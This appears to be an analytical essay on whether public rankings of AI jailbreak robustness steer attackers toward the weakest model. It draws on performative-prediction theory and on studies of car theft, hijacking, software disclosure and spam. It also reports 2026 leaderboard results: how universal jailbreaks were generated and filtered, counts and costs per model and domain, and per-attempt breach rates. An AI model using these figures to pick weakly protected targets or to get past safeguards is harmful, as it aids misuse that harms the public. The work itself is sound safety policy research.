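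Real repair times vary widely. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes about two months of coordinated work in 2026 on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites, during which the teams prepared protections before disclosing the flaws. Safeguards on AI models can take much longer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest ones they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They also found that a new version can fix only part of the problem. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found by expert testers fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains.

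Assuming that nobody repairs anything without publication also favours publishing. If the developer would have found the weakness on its own and fixed it after 26 weeks, the total without publication is about 3,970, and publishing lowers it only if the published weakness is fixed within about 6 weeks. A tester who can get the same repair by telling the developer privately has a weaker case for publishing first.

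An out-of-date ranking can help defenders. If the tester never updates the 24% figure after the repair, two-thirds of attackers keep attacking a system that now breaks only 5% of the time. Attackers then succeed 5.5% of the time overall, slightly less often than with an accurate ranking.

### Changing the assumptions about attackers

Some attackers will know about the weak system before anyone publishes a ranking. If half of all attackers already choose with λ = 10, overall success before publication is 14.1% instead of 10%. Publication then adds less harm, and the break-even lag rises to about 34 weeks. If all attackers already know, they learn nothing from the ranking, and any repair it prompts is a gain. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for weaknesses that attackers discuss openly and developers have ignored.

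Some attackers can't switch systems, perhaps because they have access to only one or want to misuse an AI agent that a particular company has installed. If only a quarter of attackers can switch, overall success peaks at 12.1%, and the developer has about 36 weeks. Attackers who can switch may still prefer a stronger system if the weak one gives poor help. If a successful attack on the weakest system is worth a quarter as much as one elsewhere, the expected value of attacking it is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, less than the 0.10 for the next system.

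So far, each system's own rate has stayed the same until someone repaired it. But a crowd of attackers may share tips and write better attacks, making a weak system weaker. Timm and colleagues found that expert guidance generally raised success rates most where safeguards were already weakest. Suppose the weakest system's rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 points by which its share of attacks exceeds 25%. Publishing its rate of 24% raises its share to 67% and its rate to 28.2%. The published figure for that system is then wrong, as is the average, and overall success is 21%. Similarly, in finance, trades made in response to a Value-at-Risk estimate change the volatility it measures.

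Publication may also change the number of attackers. A widely reported ranking could attract people who had never thought of attacking these systems. If it permanently raises the number of attempts by 20%, the break-even lag falls from 16 weeks to about 9. Publication could also deter people, especially if every system on the list looks hard to break. But it would have to cut attempts by about 45% to reduce the number of successful attacks before any repair, because the remaining attempts succeed 1.8 times as often.

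Crowding on one method can make it easier to detect. Timm and colleagues adapted publicly known techniques instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. Detection helps defenders in the model too, but it doesn't fully offset the effect of publication. Suppose the developer of the weakest system never reads the ranking and repairs the system only after seeing 1,000 successful attacks on it. Without publication, there are 60 successful attacks a week and the repair comes after 17 weeks. With publication, there are 161 a week and the repair comes after about 6 weeks. The year's total across all systems is still higher with publication, at about 3,970 compared with 3,520, because readers of the ranking favour the next-weakest system for the rest of the year, while uninformed attackers would have spread out evenly.

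### A prediction that allows for its own effect

The tester could try to correct for the extra effort by publishing a figure that will be right after attackers have read it. Economists argued for decades about whether such figures exist. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting was impossible with statistics and economic theory alone, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

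Grunberg and Modigliani gave the classic reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which people can act on. If publishing the prediction P leads to the outcome R(P), a correct public prediction is a fixed point of R, where R(P) = P, like the equilibrium volatility in the finance model. Such a point exists whenever the outcome has fixed limits and R is continuous (has no jumps). For example, if the outcome is a rate between 0% and 100%, it can't be lower than a published prediction of 0% or higher than one of 100%. Because R has no jumps, R(P) must equal P for some P in that range.

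For the weakest of the four systems, the tester can find a figure that stays correct after publication by repeatedly publishing the latest true rate. Publishing 24% leads to a true rate of 28.2%. Publishing 28.2% attracts more attackers and raises the rate to 29.1%. The rate settles at 29.2%, where the published figure is correct and about 77% of attacks go to the weakest system.

A tester who wanted to publish 29.2% at once would have to know how attackers respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the prediction, and may therefore never find the correct number even if it exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist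 unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A correct prediction can also do more harm than an incorrect one. When the tester publishes the outdated 24%, overall success is 21%. Publishing 29.2%, which is exactly right, sends even more attackers to the weak system and raises overall success to 24%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a more general version of this point. When predictions influence outcomes within a bounded range, a learning algorithm can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, even if people's responses change abruptly. But such predictions may still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A match between the published rate and later attacks is therefore poor evidence that publishing it was a good idea.

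### When attackers change their input

Attackers can also stay with one system and change what they send to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant sees the rule and may change its input at a cost. Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so it changes its input only if it can turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original input.

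One example is a school that selects students by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and a family will buy up to 30 more to get a child in. If the school announces a cutoff of 100, families with as few as 70 books will qualify. If it announces 130, only families that began with at least 100 will qualify. The higher cutoff selects the children the school wants even though everyone knows the rule, but families that began with 100 to 129 books must buy more that they don't need.

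A filter that screens requests to an AI system is a rule of the same kind. A person who rewords a harmful request to get past it spends time doing so, or gets a less useful answer if the new wording loses some of the meaning. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, assuming for example that a spammer loses money by removing a link to malicious software. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of what spammers lose by gaming was somewhat wrong.

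The theory gives some support to designing safeguards on the assumption that attackers know how they work. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. But they allow that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, and prove that for some cost functions no efficient method comes close to the best possible rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their Contestant also faces only one Jury, so the model leaves out a person who tries another AI system after one refuses them, just as it leaves out a rejected family taking its books to a school with a lower cutoff.

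### When retraining settles down

Performative prediction generalises these cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, for instance, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

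PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. Another model might still do better on the data that its own use would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own use produces.

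Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1.

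For a single published number judged by its squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, so a one-point change in the published number must change the outcome by less than one point. Repeatedly publishing the weakest system's rate meets this condition. The distance from the final 29.2% falls from 5.2 points to 1.0 and then to 0.2.

If the response is too strong, or the loss lacks the right shape, retraining can swing back and forth forever. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that once the response is even slightly too strong, finding a stable model to high precision is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

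### What changes when attackers jump

The convergence result requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes this smoothness, whereas strategic classification starts from what people want. A single attacker may switch abruptly from one system to another as soon as the ranking reverses. A large and varied population of attackers can still respond gradually, because its members switch at different points. The assumption fails when many attackers want the same thing and follow the same ranking, because they all switch at once.

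Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of what can then go wrong. An outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. No prediction is stable, and repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A monthly bulletin could have a similar problem if it named whichever of two equally weak systems attackers had used most. If attackers expected closer monitoring of the named system and all switched to the other, each bulletin would describe the past month correctly but be wrong as a prediction of the next.

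*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that choosing at random among several models restores stability, whatever the response looks like. In the example with the jump, a forecaster could pick at random between a number just below one half and one just above it. The outcome would then be 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, and no other fixed number would fit those outcomes better. However, each prediction would still be wrong by about one half, so this kind of stability would be little use for predicting where the next attack will come.

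Timing causes another problem. In the basic theory, people respond to the current model and have no memory of earlier ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) allows the response to depend on the past, and also considers groups that learn of a change at different speeds. In one of its examples, retraining converges for any ε below 1 if the population has no memory, but only for ε below 1/2 if it does. Attackers surely learn at different speeds too, since a few will read a new ranking on the first day and others will hear of it months later. Those who hear of a weakness after it has been repaired never benefit from it.

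The basic theory also covers only one organisation making predictions, whereas attackers choose among systems from several developers. When one developer improves its safeguards, the attackers it turns away change the traffic that another receives. The second developer adjusts, which may send some of them back. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition under which retraining is guaranteed to converge despite such loops. The strength of each developer's influence on each of the others goes in a table, and the table's spectral radius must be below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows in each round over the long run. With two developers who affect only each other, it is the square root of the product of the two influences. If these are 2 and 0.4, it is √0.8, or about 0.89, so disturbances die out even though one influence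 is greater than 1.

Even this extension assumes smooth responses. Research on ordinary users comes closer to describing how attackers move between systems. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) models people choosing among competing platforms, each of which learns only from the people who choose it. The paper finds that the platforms can become too specialised. If attackers avoid well-protected systems, the developers of those systems may likewise see fewer new attacks and learn less from them.

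Finally, in the theory, the goal of retraining is to reduce a model's error. Someone who publishes safety figures presumably cares more about reducing successful attacks, and these goals can conflict, as in the 29.2% example.

### Self-defeating, self-fulfilling and harmless figures

Two things can change the average success rate after publication. Attackers can move between systems, and the systems' own rates can change. If s and p are the shares and rates before publication and s′ and p′ those afterwards, the change in the average is

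Σ (s′_i − s_i) p_i + Σ s′_i (p′_i − p_i).

In the four-system example, the first term is +8.2 points after publication and the second is zero. After the repair, the first is +0.6 and the second is −4.4.

A published average is self-defeating when the two terms don't cancel out. Attackers' movement between systems can cause this on its own only if they learn something new from the figure, are able to switch, and favour systems that are weaker (or stronger) than average. A single system's rate is self-defeating only if people react by improving their attacks on it or by repairing it. The published figure can become too high or too low, and publishing it can still do good. If the repair comes after 8 weeks, the 10% average is too low until then and too high for the rest of the year, but about 1,000 fewer attacks succeed than without publication.

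A figure is self-fulfilling when it starts out false and people's reactions make it true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, traces the term to the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined it in 1948. Suppose the fourth system's true rate is 10%, but a faulty test puts it at 24%. Publishing the 24% figure still draws 67% of attacks to that system, 42 points more than before. If extra attention raises the rate by 1 point per 10 points of share, as in the earlier example, the true rate becomes 14.2%. The published figure is still false, and repeated accurate tests would bring it down to about 11%. For 24% to become true, the 42-point increase in share would have to raise the rate by 14 points, or one point for every three.

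Palacio-Vera distinguishes between two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and can make a prediction come true. "Hermits" avoid what they expect others to do, like drivers who stay off a road they expect to be busy, and tend to make predictions fail. Attackers who share tools have reason to be trackers, while those who fear that a crowd will attract monitoring have reason to be hermits.

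Publication is harmless if it changes neither attackers' choices nor the number or quality of their attacks. This is likely if attackers already knew the figure, can't switch systems, or can't tell from the results which systems are weaker. The gaps between systems also matter, because switching alone can't raise the overall success rate above the rate for the weakest system. In the example, that limit is 14 points above the average. If the four rates were 9%, 10%, 10% and 11%, the overall rate would rise by only one point even if every attacker chose the weakest system.

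## Do attackers outside AI respond to published security information?

Economists and criminologists have measured how car thieves, hijackers and hackers react when they learn something about a defence. In the studies of car theft and hijacking, criminals saw advertising or a metal detector and learned which targets were protected, without anyone publishing a score. The studies of software flaws and spam come closer to a published safety metric, because someone released information about a weakness on a known date.

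### Hidden and advertised trackers in cars

Lojack is a radio transmitter, about the size of a deck of cards, hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that American police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack and roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has Lojack.

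Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied what happens when thieves know that some cars carry Lojack, a hidden tracker, but can't tell which. Lojack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had spread to 12 American markets by the end of 1994. The data covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994. Car thefts fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of each state. NBER puts the effect in central cities at one fewer theft a year for every three Lojacks. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had the tracker, the fall in thefts benefited every owner in the area, and the people who bought Lojack received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Other kinds of crime hardly changed, so there was no sign that thieves had switched to them.

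That effect is large given that only about 2% of cars carried the device five years after it reached an area. University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, offers an explanation. If 3% of cars have a tracker and a workshop strips 50 stolen cars a year, the chance that at least one of them leads the police to the workshop is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. At 100 cars a year, it is 95%. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack trackers helped the police break up 53 such workshops.

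Lojack needs the cooperation of the local police, so the company entered one city at a time. Those cities averaged 1.8 car thefts per 100 residents, against 1.2 across all 57 cities, so they were not a random sample. Crime was also changing quickly in those years. The tracker therefore can't account for all of the raw declines that followed its arrival, such as 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark.

In Mexico, thieves did know which cars to avoid. Starting in 2001, Ford fitted free Lojack trackers to certain new models, nine in all, in four states that include Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers ran a publicity campaign that named the models. Ford sold the same cars at the same price without the tracker in the rest of the country. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to examine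 thefts in four groups of cars. It compared each group with its own earlier trend, rather than with the other states, because thieves might have moved there.

| Group of cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models, Lojack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Lojack models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
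| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Theft of cars protected by Lojack fell by 48%. Theft of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52%, which offset 18% of the reduction. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks the market for stolen parts explains the pattern, because a buyer who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another model.

The 18% figure includes only thefts that moved to the same models elsewhere. The study found no clear shift to other models, but those groups are so large that it could easily have missed one. For other models in the Lojack states, the standard error is 236 and the 95% range runs from about 760 fewer thefts to about 165 more, so all 119 prevented thefts could have moved to those models. That is less likely because cars in the same categories as the protected ones, such as minivans, showed no increase.

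The Mexican programme also included a small test of hidden protection. The tracking service was free for a year. Only 60% of owners then renewed it, and thieves could not see which ones had. Theft risk was 51% lower than expected in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second. Either thieves didn't know the service could lapse, or a 60% chance that the police would track the car deterred them almost as much as certainty did.

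### Metal detectors and other kinds of attack

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings dropped to 11 in total between 1973 and 1976. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more in that period if there had been no screening and the odds of arrest had stayed at their 1972 level, according to *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005).

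Landes did not study what would-be hijackers did instead. *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) models a terrorist group that divides its limited resources among kinds of attack until each brings the same expected gain per dollar. If a government makes one kind more expensive, the group shifts resources to the others.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether security policies shift terrorists from one kind of attack to another, using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression to predict the count of each kind of attack from recent counts of all kinds, then checked whether the counts shifted when a policy began. This method can detect a rise in kidnappings that accompanies a fall in hijackings. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have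 Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, report that metal detectors reduced hijackings by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about 4 a quarter at first and by just over 5 in the longer run.

By that count, the detectors prevented more than twice as many incidents as they displaced. But hijackings before 2001 usually killed few people, and an updated analysis found that incidents with casualties rose by about 9 per quarter in the short run and 12 in the long run. Fortifying American embassies similarly led to fewer sieges, which had usually injured nobody, and more assassinations of staff who had left the grounds.

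This evidence is weaker than the evidence on cars. The detectors arrived almost everywhere at once, so there is no unprotected group of airports to compare, and anything else that changed in the early 1970s could have affected the result. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme reviews, summarises a 2006 analysis that pooled five studies of airport security. The pooled results showed about 6 fewer hijackings and about 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably count many of the same events.

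Dugan and colleagues raise a harder problem for the substitution account. They collected 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, classified the hijackers' motives for the 828 before 1986, and modelled the time between attempts. They found that screening and other policies reduced hijackings by people without a terrorist purpose, such as those who wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, but found no significant reduction in terrorist hijackings. If terrorists kept hijacking planes at about the same rate, it is less clear that their kidnappings and assassinations replaced hijackings. The studies used different data and methods, so both could be partly right, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

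Hijackers also seem to have learned from news of each other's successes. A 1986 study by Holden, which Dugan and colleagues describe, examined hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful extortion led to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed attempts had no measurable effect. Dugan and colleagues, using a longer record, also found that attempts became more frequent after a cluster of successes but not after a cluster of failures.

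### Publishing a flaw and releasing its patch

Researchers can precisely date the release of information about software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Public databases give each known vulnerability an identifier and a publication date. The vendor may release a patch, an update that removes the flaw, on that day, later or never.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, separate the effect of publishing a flaw from that of patching it. In their model, an attacker can make up to κ attempts at a cost of c each, after paying C₀ for working attack code. A share n of computers has the flaw, a share θ of their users has installed the patch, and each success is worth ρ. The expected profit is

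κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c) − C₀.

When a flaw is published, more attackers learn about it and C₀ falls. A patch raises θ as users install it, but it can also lower C₀, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at $1 each, 20% of computers have the flaw, a success is worth $10 and the attack code costs $500. The attack is profitable until 25% of users have installed the patch. If the patch lowers the cost of the attack code to $100, the attack stays profitable until 45% have installed it. Whether a patch reduces attacks in its first weeks therefore depends on how much attackers already knew and how quickly users install it.

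Arora and colleagues measured this with 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to attract and record attacks. The honeypots ran for nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact them, so ordinary traffic could not be mistaken for an attack. The team matched the recorded traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, some of them still secret, and followed each as its status changed.

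In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also makes the flaw public, added 0.25, though that figure is within the margin of error. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, publication also increased attacks, by 0.11 a day, but a later patch increased them by another 0.17.

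The two results for patches conflict partly because they average over long periods. When the analysis accounted for the time since publication and patching, a patch for a public flaw reduced attacks immediately, but they then rose slowly. A patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded. Attackers also moved faster when they had a patch to study. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if a patch was released with the flaw, and 40 days after if it wasn't.

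These effect sizes are not very reliable. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so a few flaws heavily influence the averages. The analysis with time effects predicts dozens of attacks per computer per day for a typical published flaw, but the honeypots recorded less than one on average. The finding that publication without a patch increases attacks is better supported, because it appears in every version of the analysis.

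In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million real Windows machines running Symantec security software to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched four years of download records for each file's first appearance. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they hit fewer than 1,000 machines.

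After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000. The number of distinct malicious files rose by 183 to 85,000 a day, depending on the flaw. Some of the files were probably repackaged copies, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains most of the increase. They think criminals copied attacks that had already worked.

The increase is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to tell how much of it disclosure caused. The study has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and it doesn't separate the effect of disclosure from that of releasing a patch. Attackers had already targeted all 18 flaws before disclosure, so they are weak evidence about typical flaws. Defenders may also disclose a flaw because attacks on it have started to spread, in which case some of the growth would have happened without disclosure.

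### From disclosure to attack in 2025 and 2026

In recent data, attacks come before publication more often than they used to. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that, in 2025, 28.96% of flaws known to have been exploited showed evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reports that Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, 15% more than the year before, and that attacks now begin an average of seven days before disclosure.

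Publication can't have caused attacks that came before it, so the attackers' own discoveries matter more for these flaws. But the average can be minus seven days even if most attacks come after publication, because a few flaws that attackers used in secret for a year, like those that Bilge and Dumitras found, can lower it a lot. In VulnCheck's data, the first sign of an attack came after the day of publication for about 71% of the flaws. Even when attackers find a flaw first, disclosure may lead many more to exploit it.

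What defenders publish also affects attacks. Security researchers sometimes release exploit code, a working demonstration of an attack, along with the description of a flaw. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that when such code came out before a patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Flaws with public code had about 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Part of that gap must reflect which flaws researchers write code for, since researchers and criminals are both drawn to widely used software.

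In some cases, attackers have used the published code directly. SC Media reports that Fortinet patched a critical flaw in one of its network security products in February 2023. Researchers released demonstration code the following week, and attacks reached a set of honeypots six days later. Every attacker the researchers observed had used a modified version of the public code, and some had changed little more than the address of their own server.

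Attackers ignore many other disclosures. In 2016, a researcher named Cashdollar published three flaws in add-ons for Joomla, a program for building websites. Criminals showed no sign of interest for nearly a year, according to Decipher's *Web Application Bugs From Disclosure to Exploit*. Counts of exploited flaws leave out cases like this, so they overstate how often publication leads to an attack.

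### Ranking organisations by the spam they send

Research on spam comes closest to an experiment on leaderboards. Much spam comes from computers that criminals have taken over without the owner's knowledge, so a network that sends a lot of it probably has poor security. Anyone who receives the spam can measure it, whether or not the organisation running the network cooperates.

Tang, Linden, Quarterman and Whinston (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison*, studied 1,718 networks in eight countries. They ranked networks by outgoing spam and published the worst offenders in only some of the countries. Outgoing spam fell by about 16% where the rankings were public. Organisations made less effort when the worst network on the list sent far more spam than theirs, presumably because they looked good by comparison.

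The countries in that study could have differed in other ways. *How would information disclosure influence organizations' outbound spam volume?* (He, Lee, Han and Whinston, 2016) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 7,919 American organisations to groups. Some received a private report comparing their spam with that of others in their industry, and others received the report and had their results published. Only publication produced a significant reduction in spam, and only among organisations that had been sending large amounts.

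These experiments support the claim that a public ranking can make the ranked parties improve, especially those near the bottom. They measured attackers' response only indirectly, through spam. If criminals had used the list to find poorly protected networks, spam from those networks should have risen, so any such effect was smaller than the improvement. However, an organisation can improve its rank by blocking outgoing spam at the edge of its network, which leaves its computers infected.

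### Company risk statements and later breaches

Many companies listed on American stock exchanges mention cybersecurity among the main risks in their annual reports. *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013) tested whether the wording of these disclosures predicts breaches. Its model used the text to predict which companies would later appear in the news for a breach, and was right about 77% of the time. Companies that described steps to reduce the risk were less likely to have a breach than those that only described the danger.

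Companies choose what to write, and the reasons for their choice also affect their risk of a breach. A correlation between what they write and whether they are breached therefore doesn't show that the statements attract attackers, or that describing precautions keeps them away. Suppose 100 companies hold valuable data and 100 don't. In the first group, 80 companies disclose a cyber risk and 20% of the group suffers a breach. In the second, 20 disclose one and 5% of the group suffers a breach. Even if disclosure has no effect within either group, 17 of the 100 companies that disclosed will have a breach, compared with 8 of the 100 that didn't.

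Differences in detection also make the comparison harder. A company with good monitoring may write more about its risks and also discover more breaches, while one that never notices an intrusion will look safe in the data. To learn whether attackers react to the statements, researchers would need a change in disclosure unrelated to the companies' own risk, and records of attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

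### Why the cases differ

Hidden car protection helped everyone in American cities, while advertised protection in Mexico sent some thieves elsewhere. A leaderboard of AI models resembles the Mexican programme because it names the protected targets. But keeping the names secret would probably deter less in AI than it did with cars. A thief who picks the wrong car may lose a workshop and go to prison. Someone refused by an AI model usually loses a few minutes, or at worst an account, and can try another model. Even on aircraft, Landes found no deterrent effect from sky marshals, armed guards who travelled as ordinary passengers. Gaibulloev and Sandler note that the marshals kept their identity hidden for fear that a shot would pierce the fuselage, so hijackers had little reason to fear them.

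Displacement also depends on how close the substitutes are. In Mexican states within 320 kilometres of the Lojack area, theft of the protected models rose by 156%. Farther away, the estimated increases were smaller and not statistically significant. Whether a different kind of attack is a close substitute depends on what the attacker wants. Kidnapping can work nearly as well as hijacking for a group that wants publicity, but not for someone who wants to get to Cuba.

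The speed of repair also matters, as it did in the invented example of four AI systems, where it decided whether publication helped. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work, including some of their own, which found that vendors release patches sooner when someone discloses a flaw early, but patches help only if users install them. Cyentia Institute found that organisations fixed flaws in Google and Microsoft products in roughly 22 days, but took more than 900 days to fix the same share of flaws in Linux or in products from SAP, a supplier of business software. An attacker who reads about a flaw on the day of publication therefore has about three weeks to exploit it in the first case and two and a half years in the second.

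## Do rankings of AI safeguards send attackers to the weakest model?

Car thieves in Mexico could learn from Ford's advertising which cars to avoid. Attackers can now learn something similar about AI models from several public rankings. FAR.AI launched one of the most detailed, the AI Security Leaderboard, on 29 July 2026. It puts a price on breaking each company's flagship model.

### The July 2026 leaderboard

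Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. A program randomly combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,000 static attacks, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

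Testing every attack on every request and every model would have taken more than two million trials, so the team filtered the attacks in stages. An attack passed the first stage if it worked on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, and the second if it worked on at least 12 of 24 new ones. It counted as universal if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
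|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The two strongest models may still have universal jailbreaks, even though the random search found none. If 0.3% of all random combinations were universal jailbreaks for a model, a tester who tried 1,000 of them would still find none about 5% of the time. A rate above 0.3% is therefore unlikely for these two models, whereas the measured rates were 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini.

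The other counts are probably too low. In a sample of 600 responses, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers found. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the $58 attack on Grok as one that works across every area tested. The technical report uses a weaker standard, counting an attack as universal if it passes the threshold in at least one area. An attacker with a particular aim would therefore care more about the figures for each area, the lowest of which is $24 for cyberattack help from Grok.

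Expert attacks succeeded more often than random ones, and about 77% of them were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. They did best in the same areas as the random attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and area), so a ranking based on cheap automated tests can guide a skilled attacker as well as a beginner. It may be a poorer guide for someone using adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static ones stop making progress.

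The difference between $58 and $278 would hardly matter to an organised group. The difference between $278 and $14,000 might matter, but people can reuse an attack and pass it on. If 100 people split the $14,000 cost of finding one, each would pay $140.

FAR.AI expects attackers who are refused by one model to try others until they give up, attract attention or find one whose safeguards fail. This is a judgement, and the launch post cites no data on how often attackers switch models. If FAR.AI is right, public safety depends largely on the weakest model attackers can reach.

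### Rankings since July

Two larger rankings appeared on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, whose tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models. Each model's score is the chance that a single attempt gets past its safeguards.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
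| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 18 attempts on average against Gemini 4 Neon and 71 against GPT-6.2 Astra. These are only rough estimates because real attempts aren't independent, as the earlier example of repeated requests showed. An attacker who can make 71 attempts unnoticed has little need to switch models, but switching matters more if the developer closes the account after 20 attempts.

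Gray Swan also runs public contests to collect adaptive attacks. In the November 2026 contest, which included 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contests keep the models anonymous, so they can't show whether people choose targets by reputation.

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on the same day, ranking 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. The company also plots safety scores against its measure of intelligence. Buyers can use that chart to find capable, well-protected models, but attackers can also use it to find capable models that are more likely to comply with harmful requests.

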